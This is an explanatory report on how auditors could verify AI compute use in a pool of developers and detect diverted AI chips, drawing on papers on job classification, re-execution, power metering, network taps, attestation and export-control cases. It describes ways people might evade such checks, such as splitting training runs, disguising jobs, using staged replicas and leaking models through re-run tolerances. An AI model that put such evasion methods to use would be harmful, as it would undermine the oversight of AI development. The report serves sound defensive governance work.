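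There is no sign that anyone in these tests tried to disguise a job. The researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers would use. Heim and colleagues expect classification to be harder when a customer has a reason to disguise a job. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the problem as still open and notes that the public datasets do not represent the training of the largest AI models.

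An error rate of 5% would also cause many false alarms. Suppose a pool runs 2,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are mislabelled. A classifier that caught 95% of the mislabelled jobs and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones would flag 19 mislabelled jobs and 99 honest ones, so about five in six of its alarms would be false.

Such a classifier would still be good for choosing which jobs to inspect. An auditor who examined the 118 flagged jobs could find 19 of the 20 mislabelled ones, while a random sample of 118 would include only one or two. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar process for cloud providers, in which customers declare what they are running, software compares each declaration with the measurements, and people investigate the doubtful cases.

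The classifier can help only if the real job is a different kind of job from the declared one. It might detect that a member had logged language-model training as an image-recognition test, but not that a member had logged capability research on a language model as safety research.

### Work divided to stay under a threshold

A rule that applies only to large computing jobs gives people a reason to make their jobs look smaller. In banking, splitting a large payment to avoid a reporting limit is called structuring. Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud providers to detect compute structuring, in which a developer divides or disguises a training run to make it appear to fall below a reporting threshold. Their main example is the threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked.

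The method depends on five assumptions, some of which would be easier to meet in a pool than in the cloud market as a whole.

| Assumption about the cloud market | Would it hold in a pool? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs | Yes, because the pool has only a few members |
| Providers can measure each job without reading its contents | Yes on a shared cluster, but otherwise the auditor depends on the members' records |
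| Providers know who their customers are | Yes, unless somebody steals a login |
| Providers report large jobs to each other or to a regulator | Only if the agreement requires it |
| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | Not always, since a small diversion might be worth continuing for years |

The provider first sorts individual jobs by measuring each job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed at which its computers exchange data. If all three exceed set thresholds, or if the customer declares the job as training, the provider classifies it as training. If only one or two do, the job is "potentially training". The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one, because each part of a divided run is smaller than the whole. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations, which is 1% of the legal threshold.

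The provider then adds up the operations of a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total or the rate is above the threshold for a complete training run, somebody inspects the customer's work. Seferis and Fist would set the rate threshold so low that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a leading model. By then, they argue, the model would be out of date.

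A developer could try to hide a training run by splitting it into parts or disguising it as other work. If the parts run in sequence, the developer still uses computing power at the same rate, so a test of that rate should detect the run. If the parts run at the same time, they normally have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself after every training step, and this traffic is visible. A developer who disguises the run can add fake activity but still has to do the computing that training requires.

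Seferis and Fist did not test their method on real or simulated jobs, so nobody has measured its detection probability or false alarm rate. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the remaining challenges in classifying jobs.

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a large model almost independently. They cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that reduced the necessary communication about 500-fold, but these involved only 32 chips and models of up to a billion parameters. They expect that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave noticeable traffic in the largest runs. Training methods are also becoming more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, as they estimate, regulators will have to keep lowering the thresholds. Some worrying work, such as removing the safety training from a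 model that anyone can download, already needs very little computing.

A threshold designed for the largest training runs would be far too high to detect diversion from a pool. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. The 1% diversion in the example, 72,000 chip-hours in a month, is less than a thousandth of that.

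The members could set a lower threshold, such as requiring approval for any job above 50,000 chip-hours, and have the auditor add up the chip-hours of related jobs. But honest researchers often repeat an experiment dozens of times with small changes, which would look like one run split into pieces. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few companies can afford the largest training runs, so there would be few to inspect. A pool with a low threshold would have false alarms more often.

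The pool could avoid the problem by logging every job, however small, and selecting jobs for inspection with probability proportional to their chip-hours, much as grant auditors sample payments by value. A member would then gain nothing by splitting a job, because the parts together would be as likely to be selected as the whole. If a member had diverted 1% of the logged chip-hours, 300 random draws would have a 95% chance of including some of them (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), whether the member had run one job or fifty. The auditor would still need a way to determine what each selected job had computed.

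## Checking what a known data centre computed

An auditor who picks a job from the log still has only the member's description of it. If the member also runs the machines, it can alter the log, the software and perhaps the hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) survey ways to check a cluster without trusting its operator. Their RAND working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, is about rival states that might one day sign a treaty. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, a range that includes the example pool's 10,000 chips. Much of this work goes back to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, which Baker and colleagues cite for re-running parts of a training job, using separate clusters of trusted chips and keeping secure records on the AI chips themselves.

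They divide the problem in two. First, the member must have run the code it declared on the data it declared, and that work must have been allowed. Second, the member must have done no undeclared work, either on the known chips or on chips the auditor doesn't know about. Finding missing or hidden chips takes other methods, so the assumption here is that all 10,000 are in place.

An auditor needs separate evidence that the jobs on a member's list ran as reported and that the list is complete. Re-running every listed job could confirm the first claim but would reveal nothing about a job left off the list, just as nuclear inspections of declared buildings in Iraq missed the work in undeclared ones.

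Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology but could fail against a small, loyal team. In principle, each layer could check both claims on its own, with the others as backup. A member who wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so an audit is only about as good as its ability to detect that method.

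### Fixing the records before choosing the sample

If a member knew which jobs the auditor would check, it could prepare honest records for those jobs alone. The member therefore has to commit to all its records before it learns which jobs will be checked, as with the mailbox system at nuclear fuel plants. But the records contain its code, data and models, which it won't want to hand over.

A hash gets around this. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a changed file gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The procedure has four steps:

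1. While a job runs, the member saves its code, data and settings, along with regular snapshots of the model.
2. The member sends the auditor a hash of each record, and the auditor notes when it arrived.
3. The auditor chooses some of the records at random.
4. The member loads those records onto a secure computer, which hashes them again and compares the results.

If the hash doesn't match, the member has changed the record since sending the hash. If the member can't produce the record, it fails the check. A matching hash proves only that the record is the original, and the original could be false. The auditor has to repeat some of the computation to find out whether the record is true.

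### Running a sample of the work again

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a long series of small steps. To re-execute a segment, the auditor picks two neighbouring snapshots, loads the earlier one onto trusted machines, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later snapshot. The same approach works for many other programs, such as physics simulations that save their state at intervals. If the job used a finished model to answer questions, the auditor can regenerate a random sample of the answers.

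Suppose the auditor divides the pool's 6.5 million declared chip-hours for the month into 65,000 segments of 100 chip-hours each. Re-executing 300 segments would take 30,000 chip-hours, or about 42 chips running all month. If each segment were ten times as long, re-executing 300 would take about 417 chips running all month. Shorter segments therefore let the auditor use much less compute, although the member has to save more snapshots.

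If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random re-executions will miss all of them 4.9% of the time, by the same calculation as for sampled jobs. This assumes that re-execution always recognises a false segment. If it recognises one only half the time, each check has a 0.5% chance of exposing something, and the miss rate becomes:

0.995^300 ≈ 0.22

The auditor would need about 600 checks to bring the miss rate back to 5%. If re-execution can never detect a certain kind of false record, no number of checks would expose it.

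Re-execution can also raise false alarms. Computers round numbers, and AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so re-running an accurately reported segment can give a slightly different result. If 1% of accurately reported segments failed to match, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. For that chance to fall to 5%, no more than about one in 5,800 could fail to match. The auditor could accept small differences, but that would make it easier for a false record to pass.

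Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that computations can be repeated with the same results. They list six reasons why a finished model might give different answers to the same question, and a fix for each. For example, the member can record the random numbers it used, keep the same requests grouped together, and use whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to repeat exactly, though in some experiments the random variation from the hardware was small compared with the signs of a false record.

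Researchers worry more about records that a member has designed to pass an audit. A re-run might match these records even though the member never did the original work. To make such records harder to construct, Choi and colleagues proposed in a 2023 paper that a model's starting weights and the order of its training data should be random in a way the auditor can verify. Models tend to memorise the data they have seen most recently, so an auditor can also test a snapshot of the model for signs of that data.

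Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences. A random data order is also incompatible with training in which the model generates new data as it goes. The 300-segment calculation assumes that many segments are false. If a member combined records of different jobs into one, the only false segments might be at the joins, which a random sample would probably miss. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment.

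Both sides must accept the machines used for the re-runs. In Baker and colleagues' version, the auditor supplies and guards a small trusted cluster. A lot of information can enter the building, but the member controls what leaves and lets out only a short verdict. A trusted cluster of a few dozen chips would be enough for the example pool.

Even a perfect match confirms only what was computed. Someone still has to examine the code, the data and the finished model to judge the computation's purpose, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate task.

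### Measuring everything the chips did

To find undeclared use, the auditor must measure all the work the chips did and subtract the declared work. A meter on each server would expose work on supposedly idle chips. It is much harder to tell whether a chip that the log lists as busy spent all that time on the declared job.

Baker and colleagues suggest three methods, which an auditor could partly combine. The first is to calculate how long the declared work should have taken. Suppose a chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and efficient training code reaches half that speed. A job of 1.8 × 10^23 operations should then take:

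1.8 × 10^23 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 100,000 chip-hours

If the member logged 125,000 chip-hours for this job, 25,000 are unexplained. The member may have used them for something else, or its code may have reached only 40% of the top speed. Real workloads run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of top speed. An auditor who assumes the best achievable speed will accuse honest members whose code is slow, but assuming a typical speed gives members with fast code spare hours they could divert. Baker and colleagues suggest offering slow operators technical help, although a faster rival may not want to share its methods.

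The second method is to estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. The energy an operation needs varies with the precision of the numbers, the amount of data moving to and from memory, and the chip's speed and temperature. During training, chips also often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching a stored result, so the auditor has to allow for chips performing more operations than the model required. This is less of a problem when chips run a finished model, because they don't normally repeat calculations then.

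In the third method, the auditor runs the declared job on trusted machines and compares its power use over time with the pool's. The method assumes that nobody can do the job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern of power use, which Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to test.

Suppose these methods together measure the pool's total use with a standard error of 2%. Capacity is 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so one standard error is 144,000. Under the test for nuclear material described earlier, the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 3.3 standard errors:

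3.3 × 144,000 ≈ 475,000 chip-hours

This equals 660 chips running all month, or 6.6% of the pool. If a member diverted 100 chips for the month, the chance of an alarm would be about 13%, compared with 5% if nobody had diverted anything. To detect those 100 chips reliably, the auditor would have to reduce the standard error to about 0.3%.

The 2% error is an assumption, and the real error could be larger. But the calculation suggests that an auditor should spend money on better meters rather than more re-executions. Under the earlier assumptions, 300 re-executions have a 95% chance of exposing a member who falsely declares 1% of the pool's work. A member who leaves about the same amount of work out of the log has a 13% chance of setting off an alarm, and another 300 re-executions would not raise that chance.

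As with weekly balances at a nuclear plant, however, more measurements help only if their errors are independent. If they are, a year of monthly measurements would lower the smallest reliably detectable diversion from 660 chips to about 190 (660 ÷ √12). But if the whole 2% error came from the auditor's estimate of how much energy an operation needs, the same mistake would recur every month and the limit would stay at 660 chips. Extra meters wouldn't help either, because the auditor would use the same faulty formula on their readings.

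Some causes of error affect a whole cluster at once. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, nearly as much as the error assumed here. An auditor could look for such errors by running jobs of known size on the pool's own chips at different hours.

The auditor also has to decide where to put the meters. A meter on each chip would be the most precise but might require changes to the server's design. A meter on each server or rack is simpler, but it also measures the power used by other equipment, which the auditor has to estimate and subtract. Baker and colleagues conclude that checks from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small fraction of undeclared use. Such checks may not suit a pool that wants to detect a 1% diversion.

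### Recording what enters and leaves

A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so taps between them could reveal a job that is missing from the log.

Taps between chips would show an auditor the most, but these connections carry around a terabyte a second, their designs are often secret, and manufacturers package the chips together with their memory. Connections between servers are easier to tap and carry about a tenth as much data, though they reveal less. A tap that kept all of this data would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to save random samples or process the data as it arrived. The auditor would then have to prove from the captured data that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

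Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, reduce the volume by tapping only the links between the cluster and the outside world. Their design, published through Oxford's AI governance programme, is for a device that handles every packet of data going in or out:

1. The device overwrites the parts of the packet's address information in which someone could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one.
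2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor.
3. A glass splitter on that cable gives the member a copy, so the member can confirm that the auditor receives nothing else.
4. The member stores the contents. If the auditor later asks about a particular hash, the member sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work.

The device has no processor that both sides must trust. When it needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both numbers determine the result, so neither side can control it.

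Each hash covers a group of packets, and the size of the group is a compromise. Hashing every packet separately would produce an enormous number of hashes. A single hash for a whole month would need almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating the month's work. If a hash covers 150 packets and two answers take up 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second, so the facility has to reproduce both answers to check it.

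Very small groups would also put the member's secrets at risk. If a hash covered only a few words, the auditor could hash every likely phrase and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised machine could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

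The device is meant to stop a member from secretly taking results out of the cluster. It doesn't detect undeclared work directly, but it could still be useful to a pool, because a member that trained a product model on diverted chips would have to get the model out before selling it. But some capability research produces a result that fits in a sentence, such as which of two training methods works better, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't block very small leaks.

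Larger leaks are also possible when re-runs don't match exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a one-terabyte model could be leaked from a 200,000-chip cluster in under three days by hiding its data in the tolerated differences. The same calculation gives about 46 days for a 10,000-chip pool. They expect exact repeatability to prevent most of this leakage, and cite recent work in which AI developers achieved it for finished models.

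Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000 megabits a second. They estimate that, for a cluster of 100,000 chips, the member would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. A 10,000-chip pool with the same output per chip would need about €2.3 million of hard drives. They assumed very wasteful storage, so the real cost could be much lower. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

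### An isolated room for the checks

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes a system that combines taps and re-execution. Simple taps continuously record hashes of the traffic. When the auditor asks about a random sample, the member sends the stored data to an isolated room in its own facility, so confidential data never leaves the site.

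Both sides put their own computers in the room. Each computer rebuilds the sampled job from the raw traffic, checks it against the hashes, runs it again and tests whether it complied with the agreement. A verdict leaves the room only if both sides' computers produce the same one. By default, it contains little more than the hashes the auditor asked about.

Cankaya considers this duplication necessary because rivals are unlikely to trust the same chip. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Both sides therefore need to be able to inspect only simple parts, such as glass splitters and devices that let light travel one way.

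A check can fail in three ways, and each needs a different response:

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| The member can't produce data that matches the hash | The member has failed the check |
| The data matches the hash, but the re-run gives a different result | The record was false or something broke |
| The two sides' computers disagree | No verdict leaves the room, and an investigation begins |

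Cankaya leaves a large gap by not specifying how the investigation should work. The checks will lose much of their deterrent effect if a cheating member can blame every mismatch on a fault, and the agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every fault as cheating. The Tokai dispute suggests that a pool's members should agree on the procedure before the first check.

The design also depends on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no cable or radio link bypasses the taps. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use for the H100, the pool's chips would cost $300 million, so the targets would be $30 million and $3 million. The $3 million would barely cover the drives in the Oxford estimate.

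### Limiting the links between chips

An auditor could also limit the traffic between groups of chips instead of recording it. Groups that are training one model together have to keep exchanging updates, while groups that each run their own copy of a finished model barely need to communicate. This limit could therefore block large training runs without affecting the use of finished models.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this idea under the supervision of a MIRI researcher. They used two servers with two AI chips each. Traffic between the servers averaged about 1 gigabyte a second during training, and was about 10 kilobytes a second, 100,000 times less, when running a finished model. In other training runs, traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would prevent training from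 finishing in a reasonable time.

Image generation, which is permitted, came closer to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips at the start exceeded the limit, so the rule would need an exception for that step.

They also tried a training method that exchanges updates only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sending that much at 1 megabyte a second would still take about 28 hours. They conclude that the limit still works against this method, but they consider better low-communication training the main threat to the idea.

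Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their mechanism on only four chips, and they acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic and that the mechanism has several major downsides. In their proposed procedure, the operator installs the monitoring software and reports the results, so the auditor would also need proof that the software covers every cable and that nobody has altered the figures.

A limit like this would suit a pool that only tests finished models, but not one that trains models for safety research, because it would block the permitted training along with any product training.

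### Signed records from the chips

The checks described so far examine a chip from the outside. In on-chip attestation, the chip itself produces a signed record of what it ran:

1. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its basic software is an approved version.
2. That software records the code, data and model used in each job.
3. The chip signs the record with a secret key that the operator can't read or replace.
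4. A counter that the operator can't turn back keeps track of the number of signed records, so the auditor will notice if one is missing.

The signatures would be evidence that the operator declared its work accurately, and the counter would be evidence that it declared all of it. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any, because the auditor wouldn't have to infer anything from power use or traffic. But the software would have to recognise a model or dataset even if the operator had disguised it, which is also an unsolved problem.

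Some of the components already exist. Chip designers including Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Developers have also released a limited version of the signed records as open-source software.

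The security of these features is doubtful. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this type. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired once the chip is made, so the only remedy may be to replace the chip. The operator also has the chips in its own building, with plenty of time to look for a flaw. A shared cluster run by an outside company would avoid this last problem, but a pool whose members keep their own chips would not.

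### How ready these methods are

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Small experiments, and exact re-runs of some finished models | Reliable tests for records designed to pass, and a trusted cluster |
| Power metering | Ordinary electricity meters | An accurate way to convert power into work done |
| Network taps | Commercial taps, early prototypes and the Oxford simulation | A working version of the Oxford device, and a way to prove that nothing else ran |
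| Limits on links | A test on four chips | A test on a large cluster with an uncooperative operator |
| On-chip attestation | Secure boot, Confidential Computing and limited signed records | Chips that can resist their own operator |

Researchers disagree about how long the missing parts will take. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect operators can get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. They wrote that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work as of early 2025. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have since built prototype physical network taps.

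Cankaya is more optimistic about timing and wants a system that developers could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. Cankaya also wants the field to put much less effort into AI chips that both sides can trust, while Baker and colleagues keep such chips as one layer among several. The disagreement is partly about the order of work, as Baker and colleagues would start with pilots, then have leading security experts attack the designs, and only then mass-produce the equipment.

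None of the studies described here measured a detection probability or a false alarm rate on a large cluster whose operator was trying to cheat. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed a fully verifiable data centre. A real site could help to show whether audits work, because outsiders could try to run undeclared jobs there and count how many the auditors noticed.

A pool of companies might not have to wait for all the missing parts. Baker and colleagues assume that a government could make chip designers, manufacturers and cloud providers collude against the auditor. They point out that an auditor who trusts the counters inside the chips doesn't need power meters to estimate how much computing the chips did. Three developers that buy their chips from the same outside supplier could reasonably trust those counters, as long as the auditor reads them directly and the members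 can't alter the readings. A member such as Google, which designs its own AI chips, would need stricter checks.

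## On-site checks for diverted AI chips

The methods for checking what a cluster computed assume that the auditor already knows where all the chips are. US export controls are the main real case where that assumption has failed. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rules by ordering chips for a buyer in another country and then sending them on to China. This counts as removal because the chips physically leave the declared user. Smugglers' motives differ from a pool member's because they have made no agreement with rivals, but the inspector has much the same job of finding out whether the chips are at their declared location.

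### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, checks some foreign buyers before a shipment and others afterwards. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS specialists use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to identify high-risk shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer to confirm that all the goods are accounted for and being used as intended.

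The check ends in one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means the officer found signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access. A pool would also need an "unverified" rating. Otherwise, a member that kept its auditor out would have nothing recorded against it.

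The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These figures cover all controlled products, not only chips. Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in 2024, but most of them are not for inspectors abroad. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, one export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

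Between 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or roughly one in 14,600. This isn't a detection probability, because the total includes many harmless goods and BIS targets risky ones. But an exporter whose paperwork raised no suspicion had almost no chance of a visit.

The Office of Inspector General also found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. Most of the other 76 had been done, but nobody had rated the results and sent them to a supervisor on time. Half of them had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS had not put the Chinese companies on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because the bureau's case-tracking software cannot send reminders.

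The inspection game described earlier assumes that someone acts on whatever an audit detects. If an audit takes place half the time and detects half of diversions, the chance of being caught is 25%. If there is also a 30% chance that nobody reads the auditor's report, the chance of being caught falls to 17.5%, below the 20% needed for deterrence in that example.

### Replicas in a warehouse

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two associates with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and claimed to be their final user, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about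 $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips. At the same price per chip, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, more than the example pool contains. An inspector who visited such a buyer every month might have arrived after most of the chips had left.

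Supermicro audited the Southeast Asian company's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas and later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. The defendants evidently knew in advance about the inspection, which was due in December 2025, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment.

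The Justice Department credits an FBI investigation but does not identify the tip, record or inspection that started it, so the public evidence does not show that either audit did. Supermicro's compliance staff had become suspicious as the orders grew, held up shipments and begun audits. The indictment alleges that one defendant arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders. If that is true, the best early warning was in the paperwork, in the mismatch between the size of the orders and the space available to house them.

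Other evidence has come from paper trails. Epoch cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. This gap doesn't prove diversion, and Epoch's model allows that none of these chips were smuggled. In the smaller Hao Global case, Epoch believes that 1,776 H100 chips reached China, and a plea deal supports that figure.

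Investigators can also track chips without the buyer's cooperation. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments. A pool's auditor would probably need the members' consent to do anything similar.

### How many chips get through

Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The researchers approached the total from two directions:

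- For diversion, they listed chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, discounted doubtful allegations, and scaled the result up for cases nobody had noticed. The median was about 530,000.
- For resale, they multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the estimated sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid those sellers. The median was about 700,000.

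Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Their ranges overlap, but they are so wide that the overlap supports the estimates only modestly.

Calculating a detection rate by dividing the known cases by this total would be circular, because Epoch had to assume a detection rate to estimate the total. Its median assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). The assumption is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, including a 33% detection rate for fraud, which matches the estimate from Arthur Andersen's former clients. Finding 200,000 diverted chips would imply a total of 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, or 2 million at 10%.

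Epoch's rate also counts diversions discovered long afterwards, for example when the arrest of a repeat smuggler revealed earlier deals. A late discovery can still help enforce export controls by helping to shut down a smuggling network, but it would help the members of a pool less if the culprit had already released a product.

Earlier estimates are just as imprecise. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), an announcement from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Epoch borrowed parts of CNAS's model, so the two estimates are not independent.

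Trade statistics can provide clues to diversion without an on-site inspection. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, but it could also arise because customs offices classify the same goods differently.

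### Private auditors hired by the importer

BIS cannot visit many more sites with its present staff. *Export Auditors*, by Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a private auditor. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their audit plans and penalise any that failed to carry them out. Accounting firms, inspection companies and manufacturers could apply. BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or waive the licence requirement for importers that used an approved auditor.

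The basic method for AI chips would be random visits to data centres, where the auditor would check the number of servers and choose a few to inspect closely. Grunewald and Aarne estimate that 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if larger sites received more visits. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

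At $2.5 million for 840 visits, each visit would cost about $3,000, which seems low for trained staff travelling to data centres abroad. Aarne and Grunewald call their figure an upper bound, because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. But even if each visit cost ten times as much, the total would be only 0.05% of the price of the chips, so cost isn't a strong objection.

The conflict of interest is more serious. The importer chooses and pays the auditor, much as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Aarne and Grunewald rely on BIS to keep auditors honest through accreditation and penalties. This would deter an auditor from skipping visits, but it is less clear that it would stop one from making every visit on the approved plan and being lenient about what it saw. That risk matters because the Supermicro case allegedly involved a "friendly" auditor.

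BIS could adopt the random assignment, common fund and surprise re-checks tested in Gujarat. This would remove some of the competition that Aarne and Grunewald hope will lead to better methods, since auditors would no longer have to win each customer.

Government inspectors can also have conflicts of interest, so they are not automatically independent. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that trade-promotion staff carried out some end-use checks without guidance on how to separate potentially conflicting duties.

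More inspections would also produce more reports for BIS to act on. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme. Given the backlog the Inspector General found, those staff would have to act on the auditors' reports, not just file them. Avellar (2026) reports in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that no accreditation system existed as of July 2026.

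### Finding a chip by the speed of its reply

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

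If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away (300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can seem closer only if someone has copied the key to another device.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Working chips are present, if the inspector tests them | It takes skilled staff and applies only to the time of the visit |
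| Guided video tour | Equipment appears to be present | It is easier to stage, including with AI-generated video |
| Timed reply | The chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | It gives little information about chips in transit or storage |

Avellar suggests combining these methods, with timed replies as the first check and a visit when something looks wrong. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also favours timed replies backed by inspections. Its researchers expect the system to generate leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but think its shortcomings have received too little attention. They want a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

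Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location alone means little. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company, or an intermediary with ties to China might control it. Supporters of tracking can fairly reply that a chip found in a prohibited country is evidence of a violation, whoever is using it. The objection is stronger for a pool, where a member could use a chip for its own product without moving it from the right building.

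No US law required location checks as of mid-November 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require them for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it is now one of three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defence bill. The draft would allow inspections, company attestations or timed signals. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

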